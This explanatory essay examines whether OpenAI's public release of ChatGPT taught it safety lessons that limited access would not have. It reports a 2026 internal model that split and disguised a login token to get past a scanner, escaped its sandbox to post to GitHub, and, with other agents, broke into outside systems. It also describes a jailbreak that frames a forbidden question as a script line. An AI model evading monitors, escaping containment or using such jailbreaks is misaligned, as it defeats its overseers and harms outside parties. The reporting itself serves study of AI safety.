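# What OpenAI learned from real-world use of ChatGPT

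## What did OpenAI say it would learn by releasing ChatGPT?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. Anyone who made an account could type a question or instruction into a web page and get a written answer for free. The answers came from a language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what words come next. OpenAI called the launch a research preview and said it wanted users' feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses.

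The launch fitted OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment", in which the company releases successive systems and uses what it observes to make the next ones safer. OpenAI's main argument for the policy is that developers learn things about safety and misuse from real use that they can't learn from laboratory testing. That could be true of only some of what OpenAI learned from ChatGPT. Even where it is true, it might not justify a release to everyone, if OpenAI could have learned the same things from a few thousand users.

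### What went online in November 2022

OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a scoring model, whose scores guided the chatbot's further training. OpenAI had used much the same method for InstructGPT, a sibling model for following instructions.

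Developers also use RLHF to teach a model to refuse some requests, but the model can still fail to refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave before its release, to find jailbreaks and other bad behaviour. A moderation classifier is a separate model that labels text in prohibited categories, such as hate or self-harm, so the developer can block the text or warn the user even when the chatbot fails to refuse. OpenAI had one running at launch and expected it to miss some unsafe text and flag some harmless text.

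OpenAI also published a list of faults it already knew about. ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded right. Its answers shifted with small changes in the wording of a question, and they were often too long. When a question was vague, it usually guessed at the meaning instead of asking. It sometimes followed harmful instructions or showed bias. OpenAI therefore knew before the release that ChatGPT made things up, though the release may well have revealed how often this happened or how much harm it did.

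OpenAI hoped to learn about "issues that we are not already aware of". Users could report bad answers and content filter mistakes through the interface, and a feedback contest offered up to $500 in credits for OpenAI's paid services. The company was particularly interested in harmful answers that came up in ordinary use, without anyone trying to provoke them, and in risks that were new to it.

### Who gets to use a system

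Between a model that only its makers can use and one that anybody can use lie several steps. An access level is a matter of how many people, and what kind of people, can use a system:

- Staff: employees of the developer use the system, often in their own work.
- Invited testers: red-teamers or outside researchers whom the developer has picked, usually with a task to do.
- Private beta: a chosen or capped group of customers, who use the system for their own ends.
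- Waitlist: anyone may apply, and the developer admits people at its own pace.
- Public release: anyone who signs up gets in.

OpenAI had tried most of these before ChatGPT. Its text generator GPT-2 is the usual example of a staged release, which widens access in steps with a review before each. OpenAI published a small version in February 2019 and withheld the full model for fear of malicious use. The plan for a staged release seems to have come later, as MIT Technology Review reported that the company only recast its decision that way in May. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in November.

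According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, four research organisations had the full GPT-2 model to study while the public had only smaller versions. They learned a good deal. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that a group at the Middlebury Institute had shown how to fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI treated the small gap as a reason to release the full model. But OpenAI seems to have learned little about misuse from the public versions. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but people ran GPT-2 on their own machines, where OpenAI could not watch them, and the company admitted that it could not know of every threat.

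In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and offered access through an API, which let outside developers send text to the model from their own programs, starting with a private beta. OpenAI (2020) said it approved customers and reviewed each application before it could go live, asking among other things how open-ended the application was and who would use it.

The GPT-3 arrangement is an early example of "structured access", which *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes as a controlled interaction between a system and its user. The developer sets rules on who may use the model and for what, and keeps users from altering or copying the model to get around those rules. If the model runs in the cloud, the developer can monitor how people use it, shut out those who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that proves harmful. The developer can do little of this once people have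 their own copies. Shevlane therefore does not count GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI could not control what people did to the versions it released, and withholding the larger models was a very blunt way to prevent misuse.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives a fuller scale with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open releases make it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system, but harder for the developer to control risks. Solaiman treats gating as a separate decision, since a developer can open a hosted model to a selected group or to everyone. ChatGPT counts as hosted access because the model stays with OpenAI and people use it through a page with a text box. Solaiman noted that such ease of use brings in broader perspectives but also raises concern about misuse.

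What a developer can learn from a release depends on who uses the model and how much of that use the developer can see. Anyone with a suitable computer could run GPT-2, but OpenAI could see little of what they did with it. OpenAI could see much more of how people used GPT-3 during its beta, though far fewer people had access. ChatGPT was open to the public, and OpenAI could see much of how people used it.

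In March 2022, almost nine months before ChatGPT, OpenAI announced in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had ended the waitlist for its API, so people in supported countries could already sign up to use its language models. ChatGPT added a free and simple page. It was also an open-ended chatbot, a kind of product that OpenAI had steered its customers away from. Shevlane noted that the company did not want developers to build such a chatbot on GPT-3, whereas one that answered only mathematics questions would probably be approved. In 2020 OpenAI had described open-ended applications as especially susceptible to misuse.

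### The claim, from 2020 to 2026

OpenAI has argued since 2020 that a developer cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model, and this premise has changed less than the conclusions it draws from it. In 2020 it gave that unpredictability as its reason for choosing a private beta over general availability. In March 2022 it wrote that deployment had taught it about safety and misuse "far more than would have been possible through research alone", and then described a method of learning as much as possible at small scale before any larger launch. Those lessons came from GPT-3 and related models. In the ChatGPT launch post, OpenAI said its safeguards came from similar lessons, and it hoped an accessible interface would bring new lessons.

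OpenAI gave its best-known answer on 5 April 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old. "There is a limit to what we can learn in a lab," it wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). It said that despite extensive research and testing, it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its systems, so learning from real use was a critical part of making them safer over time. It added that monitoring let it respond to actual misuse, not just theories about misuse. OpenAI still valued laboratory work, and said in the same statement that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it.

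OpenAI also said there that it released systems "to a steadily broadening group of people". This describes the API rather well, but it doesn't fit ChatGPT on its own, which OpenAI opened to everyone on the first day. OpenAI may have counted the earlier models as the narrower stages.

OpenAI has continued to make this argument to governments. In December 2023 Aleksander Mądry, its head of preparedness, told a US Senate forum that iterative deployment had driven much of the company's understanding (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, 2023). A few months later OpenAI (2024) repeated the passage about the lab in a comment to the NTIA, a US agency that had asked for views on models whose weights (parameters) anyone can download.

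OpenAI expected lessons from weaker systems to help with stronger ones. In February 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for deploying less powerful versions first, to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems generally smarter than humans. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in 2025, explained the reasoning more fully. The company had once pictured AGI as a sudden jump, which it could practise for only by treating present systems with more caution than their power called for. It had held back GPT-2 in that spirit. (OpenAI's page now calls this caution "outsized". An earlier version, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called it "disproportionate".) OpenAI had since come to expect a series of steadily more useful systems,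 and thought it could learn something from each one about the next.

That expectation matters because lessons from ChatGPT help only to the extent that the next system fails in similar ways. OpenAI concedes in the same statement that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for future ones. It also says that people in the field who expected a jump in progress saw ChatGPT's release as a setback for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

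OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company had put into limited, monitored internal use. The model did things that the existing evaluations had not caught. On one task, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked an attempt because it contained a login token, the model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them at run time. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience had reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

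This use was entirely internal, and another of the company's examples came from an internal evaluation, so the line between the laboratory and real use is evidently not sharp. In that evaluation, the model got around its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and posted results to the public website GitHub.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then put more emphasis on safety work before release. In September he argued that older safety frameworks had dealt mainly with deploying finished models, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The article also reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe enough, before training runs that it expects to make a model markedly more capable.

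Yet on 18 November 2026, at the DealBook Summit in New York, Altman defended iterative deployment again, in what may be the strongest wording so far. He called facing reality the only way the company knows to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the *New York Times*. A second Chinese report, IT之家's *奥尔特曼称 OpenAI 没法让所有人满意，必须平衡 AI 安全与发展*, gives a milder version, in which testing against reality is one important way to understand the risks. Altman said the lessons included recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, among them those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and alleges that it failed to contain experimental systems, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is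 Safe*. OpenAI disputes the allegations. If the systems were experimental, as alleged, the lesson came from a containment failure rather than a public launch.

### How much of this needs the public?

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI gives three purposes for iterative deployment: to understand safety and misuse better, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. The last two require wide access almost by definition, because society adapts to what it encounters and people benefit from tools they have. Learning about safety and misuse doesn't necessarily require it, since OpenAI might learn a great deal from a private beta that did very little for anyone else.

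Treating OpenAI's purposes as one assumes, without argument, that learning requires a broad release because adaptation and usefulness do. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI defined iterative deployment as gradually giving people capable AI to improve their lives and helping society adjust, then supported that definition with the passage about the limits of the lab. OpenAI had also listed revenue first among its reasons for offering an API instead of publishing its models in 2020. Any of these reasons might justify a release even if OpenAI learned nothing from it, but only evidence of learning can support the claim that OpenAI learned lessons from ChatGPT's release that made later systems safer.

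That claim has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that a developer learns things from some use outside the laboratory that it does not learn from testing. This is hard to dispute, and the internal episode of 2026 is good evidence for it. The strong form is that the developer needs the general public to use the product, because it could not have learned the same things from any smaller group.

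The strong claim holds only if public use reveals things that a smaller test would miss. Scale might matter, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in ten thousand. The most relevant users, such as fraudsters or lonely teenagers, might never have joined a beta. And some effects, such as machine-written homework in every school at once, do not exist until a large part of society uses the tool.

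Most of OpenAI's wording supports only the weak claim. The limits of lab research are a reason to test a model outside the lab, but they don't show how widely to release it. The 2022 method of learning at small scale first points away from the strong claim, as does the 2025 statement that OpenAI may restrict riskier models to trusted users or constrained environments. The 2024 comment gives a concrete success. OpenAI disrupted state-backed hackers who had been using its models, which it says it could not have done if it had given the weights away. This supports hosting a model over letting people download it, but a private beta is hosted too, so the example doesn't favor a public release over a limited one. OpenAI comes closest to the strong claim in the launch post, where it hopes for an accessible interface, and in its 2023 remark that nobody can predict all the ways people will abuse a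 system. In neither place does it argue that a smaller group of users would not have been enough.

The difference matters because when a company learns from public use, the public runs into the failures first. If a few hundred monitored users would have exposed a fault, OpenAI learned little more from everyone else who encountered it. In February 2023, OpenAI said that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, and that it would then change its plans significantly.

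### Four questions for each lesson

Whether public release was needed can have a different answer for each thing that OpenAI learned. Four questions help to find it:

1. Did OpenAI know it already? The launch post's own list of faults is one place to look, and the years with GPT-3 are another. It is possible to know that a fault exists and have no idea how common it is, so a lesson about frequency can be new when the fault is old.
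2. What is the smallest access level that would have shown it? No record can settle this outright, since it concerns a release that did not happen. The best guide is whether something similar did come to light among staff, invited testers or beta customers, and whether the problem depends on numbers or on people whom a smaller release would have left out.
3. What is the evidence? Much of it comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer. Published figures, and findings that outsiders could check, deserve more weight than a general statement that deployment was instructive.
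4. Did it change what OpenAI did? The company's claim is that observation makes the next system safer, so a lesson ought to have left a trace in a usage policy, a moderation classifier or the training of a later model, and the change ought to have come after the observation that is supposed to explain it.

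## What had limited access already taught before ChatGPT?

OpenAI had been watching outsiders use its large language models for almost two and a half years when ChatGPT appeared. It opened GPT-3 to a private beta in June 2020, and developers had to join a waitlist and get the company's approval to use the API. OpenAI removed the waitlist on 18 November 2021 and attributed the change to better safeguards (OpenAI, 2021).

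That group was limited, but it soon grew large. By March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3, more than 300 apps ran on it, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. Many of the people reading those words had presumably never applied to OpenAI for access, since they were using the developers' apps. OpenAI chose the developers and could set conditions on their apps, but it did not choose the people who used them.

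OpenAI summarized its lessons from this period in a March 2022 post on safety and misuse. People had misused the models in ways the company didn't expect, academic tests had not reflected that misuse, and safety research had turned out to be good for business.

### Misuse that OpenAI had not put first

OpenAI's early research on misuse focused particularly on influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion with misleading content. The company had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018, and it worked with outside experts to show how such an operation might use a language model. This research led to OpenAI's first guidelines and detection tools, which addressed risks such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its model for writing computer code.

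By March 2022 OpenAI had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Its two examples were spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of the misuse, and had underestimated how much it would see of other kinds.

OpenAI must have anticipated spam, because when it launched the API in June 2020 it said it would cut off customers who used it for spam, harassment, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking a grassroots movement). OpenAI learned from the beta that spam deserved more attention than it had planned to give it. The racist role-play looks more like a real surprise. Someone who acts out a fantasy with a chatbot may not be trying to persuade anybody, so a researcher thinking about propaganda has little reason to look for that.

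OpenAI published no breakdown of those hundreds of cases, so it is hard to say how far the misuse departed from its forecast. The company said only that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Its rules did reflect the lesson, though. The content guidelines it published when it ended the waitlist, a year before ChatGPT existed, prohibited nine categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware. Influence operations fall under two or three of these.

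OpenAI also admitted that it had taken longer to deal with kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy. It said it had filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it at first thought of the model as an internal research project and not a product. The company could have written the policies and filtered the data before anyone outside had access, so on these points the beta mostly showed it the consequences of its omissions rather than anything new about users.

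### Tests that measured something else

OpenAI had used academic safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing models, and found that they often failed to reflect the risks it saw in practice. Some were too narrow, such as those measuring only gender bias about occupations, while others were too broad and grouped every kind of harm as toxicity. Many used multiple-choice questions, although customers were asking the model to write. The prompts were often unlike anything a customer would type, and some benchmarks left out kinds of output, such as erotic content, that OpenAI had found to accompany misuse.

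A careful reader could have spotted several of these faults without any users. For example, a multiple-choice test doesn't measure what a model writes freely. But OpenAI could hardly have found the link between erotic content and misuse except in records of real use. The company then developed its own measures of toxicity and classifiers for prohibited content, which it also used to filter the training data of later models. These were the forerunners of the moderation tools it used with ChatGPT. All of this came from experience with API customers. Measuring harm remained hard, though, and OpenAI said its internal studies of social impact had often raised more questions than they answered.

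OpenAI learned from InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, that alignment work could also have commercial value. Like GPT-3, InstructGPT began as a private beta, and developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original GPT-3. OpenAI says it built the model as part of its work on long-term alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and not for commercial reasons. Customers wanted much the same thing, a model that stays on task and produces less false or harmful output. They also needed fewer examples to show it what they wanted, which left more room in the prompt for other things.

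This was probably the most important thing OpenAI learned before ChatGPT, because it then trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way. Even without a public chatbot, the company had customers' prompts to train on and customers' choices to show that the method worked. But a customer's preference shows only that the customer is satisfied. OpenAI gave the example of fully automated copywriting, which could help the people who sell the copy but be bad for everyone who has to find reliable information among it.

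OpenAI learned much less from the API about wider economic effects. It had seen copywriting and summarising become far more productive, sometimes eliminating somebody's job, and new uses emerge, such as drawing together large amounts of written feedback. But it admitted that it didn't understand the net effect well. Evidence from a few hundred apps can show that one firm needs fewer copywriters, but it isn't enough to establish what happens to copywriters when every firm has the tool.

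### The cap on output length

The clearest example of learning in the March 2022 post is in a footnote about a rule for how much text GPT-3 would write at a time.

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-3 to mass-produce long misleading articles. People had written such articles by hand in past influence operations, and a model that could write them in seconds would remove most of the labour. So OpenAI limited the length of the model's output. In 2020, it also recommended length limits, among other safeguards, for apps that generate text.

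OpenAI also ran a pilot with a small number of customers to learn when it could safely let the model write long texts. It found that restricting output length had little effect on how often people broke its policies. It came to believe instead that short texts might be the greater risk, because propagandists can use them, for example as comments praising an article, to amplify misleading content or draw more engagement to it.

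OpenAI made a rule to address a specific fear, tested it in a pilot with a few customers and found that it had little effect. This matches the company's description of iterative deployment, and it didn't require a public release. The waitlist had ended by the time the post appeared, but OpenAI gives no date for the pilot, so it may have run before or after the waitlist ended. Either way, OpenAI chose to run it with only a few customers.

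The evidence for this is limited, however. OpenAI did not publish the length of the cap, the number of customers or the rate of violations. A small group of chosen customers is also unlikely to include anyone running an influence operation, and if nobody in the pilot wanted to write propaganda, lifting the cap could not show how it affected people who did. The pilot is good evidence that the cap did little to keep ordinary customers within the rules, but weaker evidence about the people the rule was meant to stop. The idea that short texts are more dangerous must therefore have come at least partly from somewhere else, and OpenAI said only that they "could be" the greater risk.

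A public release might not have fixed this. It would have brought in more propagandists, but OpenAI would still have had to identify them and compare what they did with and without the cap.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. The startup Latitude launched it in late 2019, before GPT-3 existed, and had more than a million players within six weeks. Latitude then got early access to GPT-3. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) reported that by August 2020, players could pay $10 a month for a version that ran on GPT-3. OpenAI's API was still in private beta, but anyone who paid for the subscription could use GPT-3 through the game.

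A great deal of what players and the model wrote together was pornographic. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* describes how its reporter turned off the game's safe mode, set out to play a princess rescuing her kingdom, and got something extremely graphic on the first try. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, told the magazine in February 2021 that the company had not expected this. He was looking for ways to let players avoid such material but didn't intend to police their stories. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported that a security researcher who had found a way into the game's stored data estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit. This is one outsider's estimate, and it covers the whole game, not only the GPT-3 version.

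Some of the stories involved children. Accounts differ on who raised the alarm. Latitude says in *OpenAI and Filters*, a later account on AI Dungeon's help pages, that it noticed players publishing such stories in early 2021 and took the matter to OpenAI. Utah Business reported that OpenAI brought its concerns to Latitude. The accounts may both be partly right if the two companies were already talking. Latitude switched on a filter on 26 April 2021 without telling its players.

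The filter worked badly. A mention of an eight-year-old laptop could set it off. One player told Vice that in a story where they played a mother, the game would not let the model mention her children. Latitude's staff read private stories that the filter had flagged, and sometimes looked at the same player's other stories, until the company stopped manual reading that August. It also banned some players by mistake. AI Dungeon blames the rush, saying OpenAI gave Latitude a choice between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked the sex and fantasy violence that are common in adventure games. Latitude believed OpenAI might shut the game down.

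Players had meanwhile examined the text Latitude used to fine-tune its model and found unsafe material in it. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model. The company later said that OpenAI's base model had also been trained on unsafe data, so the game kept producing such content and some players lost their accounts over passages they had not written.

OpenAI seems to have been poorly prepared for all this. Steven Adler, who joined in December 2020 to manage product safety, recalled in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the company did not yet have a content policy. Its terms of service and list of prohibited and conditionally allowed uses covered obvious cases such as illegal surveillance, but it was much less clear about erotica or violence towards racial and other groups. OpenAI also had no good way to detect the content it did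 want to forbid, because its filter was very inaccurate. One of Adler's first projects was to adjust the filter's confidence threshold for flagging text, which made it stricter where that mattered and less of a nuisance elsewhere.

Adler's description fits Latitude's claim that OpenAI changed its content policy because of the episode. By November 2021 OpenAI had gone further and banned all adult content on the API. It said that its system could not yet reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones, and that it hoped to allow some adult content later.

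AI Dungeon only partly supports the case for public release, because some of its problems could have been found without the public. One reporter found sexual content within minutes, and ten testers would have found it too. Someone could have found the unsafe training data by reading it beforehand, and Latitude has said that it should have screened its own. For the stories about children, it may have mattered that the players were strangers who thought their stories were private. People who want to write such stories would probably not volunteer for a test, and those who did might hold back while a developer was watching.

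Yet OpenAI learned this while it was still approving developers one by one. Only one customer had to change its product, and OpenAI could switch it off. The usual argument about lab testing and public launches leaves out this middle case, in which the public uses an app while the model's developer supervises the company that runs it.

Adler also recalls early debates inside OpenAI about AI companions and programs that act as light therapists for people in distress. So the company already knew in the GPT-3 years that people might turn to these systems for emotional support, even if it did not know how many would.

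### How OpenAI tested ChatGPT

ChatGPT itself went through several forms of limited access before its launch. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), published in MIT Technology Review, draws on interviews with four of the people who made it. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that the company had beta-tested earlier versions for a few months and that the testers liked them. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, described a red-teaming exercise in which everybody at OpenAI tried to break the model. Outside groups did the same, and some trusted users with early access sent feedback.

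Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that the model produced some unwanted outputs in these tests, but that GPT-3.5 produced all of them too. Schulman worried most that the model made things up. He reasoned that InstructGPT and other language models were already available, so ChatGPT could be released if it did better. OpenAI's own evaluations, which he called limited, suggested that it was a bit more factual and a bit safer. The team therefore prepared for this launch much as it had for earlier ones.

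OpenAI also knew about jailbreaks. Leike and Agarwal both told Heaven that the ones users found after the launch revealed no weakness the company had missed. Their claim is supported by an outsider, Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and tested an early GPT-4 some months before ChatGPT came out, first as a customer and then as a red-teamer. At one point OpenAI gave the red team a version that was supposed to refuse anything in its prohibited categories. It refused when a tester asked how to kill as many people as possible, but complied when the tester wrote the same question as a line in a script, followed by a cue for the AI to speak. A small closed group had thus shown OpenAI how easily a trained refusal could fail. Labenz found that ChatGPT resisted such tricks much better when it launched, though users soon broke it too.

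OpenAI's standard for release compared one model with another but left out the conditions in which people used them. Agarwal said the team knew GPT-3.5 was "already safe enough" because it had been out in the world. But people had mostly used it through developers' apps. In late 2021 OpenAI was still reviewing those apps before they went live (a requirement it later dropped), and it gave the developers a content filter and monitored them for misuse. With ChatGPT, anyone could ask the model anything directly, without a developer in between. In 2020 OpenAI had considered that kind of open-ended use especially risky. The API's record was good evidence of what the model might write but much weaker evidence of what people would do with a free chatbot, and OpenAI seems to have relied on it for both.

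OpenAI does not seem to have planned the launch as a very large experiment. Willison (2023) quotes an account in which many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice that ChatGPT had gone online. Some of those who did notice bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The API already had tens of thousands of developers. If those bets are any guide, OpenAI expected to learn from a group perhaps a few times larger than that, not from the million users who signed up within five days.

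### Does the API count as deployment?

OpenAI can fairly object that these lessons came from deployment. The API was a commercial product with paying customers, and the spam, the racist role-play and the problems with AI Dungeon all arose from its use. OpenAI said in 2022 that it could not have gained these insights without real-world use, which is quite convincing for some of them, such as the link between erotic content and misuse.

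This supports the weak claim, but it counts against the strong one, that the developer needs the general public, because OpenAI learned so much while it was still choosing its customers. Lessons from a private beta can't prove that a private beta is not enough. OpenAI did not make the strong claim in 2022 either. It described starting with a small user base, trying new uses with a few customers, and limiting how much text each customer could generate. The same thing happened with its image generator, DALL·E, where the early lessons came from people admitted from a waitlist. When OpenAI opened DALL·E to everyone in September 2022, its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* credited real-world use with improving the filters and so making the wider release possible.

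The two claims are easy to confuse because defenders of early release tend to compare a public launch with no launch at all. In February 2023 Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab and that a company has to release it and test it with people. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* criticises testing in the wild and quotes him as an example. But limited access had also let OpenAI test with people, including the beta customers of 2020 and the trusted users who tried ChatGPT early.

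Some of the API's lessons may have depended on having more users than a beta of a few hundred people, since AI Dungeon was open to the public and the API was a large operation by 2021. Even a restricted release can also come too early. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI's staff had disagreed over this before he arrived. Deploying GPT-3 would give them useful evidence, but at some point deploying a system would be irresponsible however much they might learn. As he understood it at second hand, the people who left to found Anthropic, a rival AI company, did not object to selling AI as such but thought OpenAI had started before it was ready, partly because it lacked the technical means to control what customers did with the model. The missing content policy and inaccurate filter that Adler found when he arrived suggest that their concern was reasonable.

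## What surprised OpenAI once the public was using ChatGPT?

The people who built ChatGPT were surprised by how many users it attracted and how much those users cared about its politics. They already knew about many of the faults that made headlines, including jailbreaks and invented facts.

Most of the evidence about what surprised OpenAI comes from Heaven's interviews with four of the developers, published about three months after the launch. People who have released a flawed product have a reason to claim that they foresaw the flaws. But if the developers say they foresaw a flaw, they can't also count it as something they learned from the release.

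### The demand

All four developers said ChatGPT's popularity surprised them. Schulman had expected it to gain a following but not to become mainstream. Liam Fedus, a scientist at OpenAI, thought it was unlikely to succeed because so many general-purpose chatbots had come before. Jan Leike said in March that the team still didn't understand why it was so popular.

The staff's low expectations were reasonable. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and that Meta had withdrawn another system, Galactica, after three days. Some OpenAI employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. Two months after its launch, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, according to two people who knew the figures, and it often went down because OpenAI ran out of computing power. MIT Technology Review's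 *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million users in January. Either figure is at least 300 times the highest guess in the staff betting pool, although the pool covered only the first week.

The model's capabilities did not surprise OpenAI. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT was not substantially more capable than earlier models on standard benchmarks, and Leike pointed out that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. ChatGPT was easier to access and use. The private beta had given Fedus confidence that people might enjoy it, but a beta with a fixed number of places can't show how many people would sign up without a limit.

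Demand for ChatGPT affected safety because more use meant more failures. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong. If 100,000 people have one conversation each, OpenAI should expect one such case. With 30 million people, it should expect 300, but the staff who handle them will have planned for only one.

### Jailbreaks and other known faults

Users quickly found many jailbreaks. Sandhini Agarwal said that in the weeks after the launch, the team went through the worst examples people had found, assessed each one and discussed how to fix it. Many of these were jailbreaks. Some had spread on Twitter, and people contacted OpenAI privately about others.

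Agarwal and Leike said the team already knew that jailbreaks were possible. Agarwal added that users had to go to convoluted lengths to get something bad out of the model, though she did not think this excused the fault. She also said it was quite easy to write prompts that got around a refusal, which seems to conflict with her remark about convoluted lengths. Perhaps she meant that the methods were elaborate but anyone could copy one once somebody had posted it.

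OpenAI added the jailbreaks people found to its training data, so that later models might learn to refuse them, and to its test data, so that it could check whether they did. It also used adversarial training, in which one chatbot attacks another and the successful attacks go into the training data. Leike expected this work to make jailbreaking a lot harder, but he wasn't sure the problem would ever go away entirely.

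Users' jailbreaks influenced later training, even though the weakness behind them was old. It is hard to say how much they helped, because the developers did not report how many jailbreaks they collected or how much better the updated models resisted them. OpenAI could also produce attacks without users, as it did in adversarial training. The public's attempts were useful to the extent that they differed from what staff or another chatbot would have come up with. Some of them probably did, since millions of people were trying for their own reasons.

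ChatGPT's invented facts and bias belong in the same category as the jailbreaks. OpenAI knew about both faults before the launch, and three months later Agarwal said the team knew the model was "still very biased".

### What scale added

Agarwal said that because ChatGPT had spread so widely, many issues that the team already knew about had come to the surface and "become critical". OpenAI wanted to solve them as soon as possible, she said. By her account, public use led the company to give known problems a higher priority.

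Wider use also produced more cases of misuse, and more varied ones. The examples that Heaven mentions range from songs about God's love for rapist priests to malicious code that steals credit card numbers. Most were new instances of familiar failures. Probably no red-teaming plan listed the songs, for example, but a tester who had seen a model write offensive material on request would have recognised the type. New instances are still useful for training, because a model that learns from a narrow set of bad requests may fail on requests outside it.

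Public use also exposed problems quickly. OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times in its first three months, based on problems found since the launch. A few hundred beta customers might have run into many of the same faults, but would have taken far longer to produce as many examples.

It's less clear that public attention gave OpenAI the right priorities. A screenshot spreads on Twitter because it is funny or outrageous. Someone who gets a plausible wrong answer about a medicine may never realise it, so they won't post about it. If OpenAI first fixed the faults that had embarrassed it most, it may have neglected less visible ones that did more harm. The company could also have treated known faults as urgent before the launch, when fewer people would have encountered them.

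Leike would presumably reply that a developer can't tell beforehand which faults will matter. He said it was very hard to anticipate the real safety problems of a deployed system, so OpenAI put a lot of emphasis on monitoring what people did with it. This is a sensible argument for monitoring, but neither he nor the others gave Heaven an example of a safety problem that was new to them, and the closest they came was a political example.

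### The row over politics

Schulman said he had underestimated how much people would "probe and care about the politics of ChatGPT". He thought OpenAI could have reduced the problem by making some better decisions when it collected training data. This is probably the most believable of the developers' comments about surprises, because he was admitting a specific mistake.

By February 2023, ChatGPT faced a backlash from the American right, where some called it "WokeGPT" (Bass, 2023, *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone*). The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* describes how National Review, Fox Business and the MailOnline accused OpenAI of liberal bias based on particular answers. In one, ChatGPT refused to write an argument for using more fossil fuels. In another, it wrote that using a racial slur is never morally permissible, even to disarm a nuclear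 bomb.

OpenAI replied on 16 February with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). Users had shared answers they considered biased or offensive, and OpenAI thought many of their concerns were valid and had uncovered real limitations. It also admitted that ChatGPT had wrongly refused some requests and wrongly fulfilled others. But it denied that any bias was intended. Its guidelines barred the human reviewers who rated ChatGPT's answers from favouring any political group, and it called biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features".

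A model can break a rule its developer sincerely holds, because the model learns the rule indirectly. OpenAI said it could not write an instruction for every possible question, so it gave reviewers a few broad categories. The reviewers rated sample answers, and the model generalised from those ratings to questions no reviewer had seen. Bias can enter through the internet text the model first learned from, the reviewers' judgement, or the way the model generalises.

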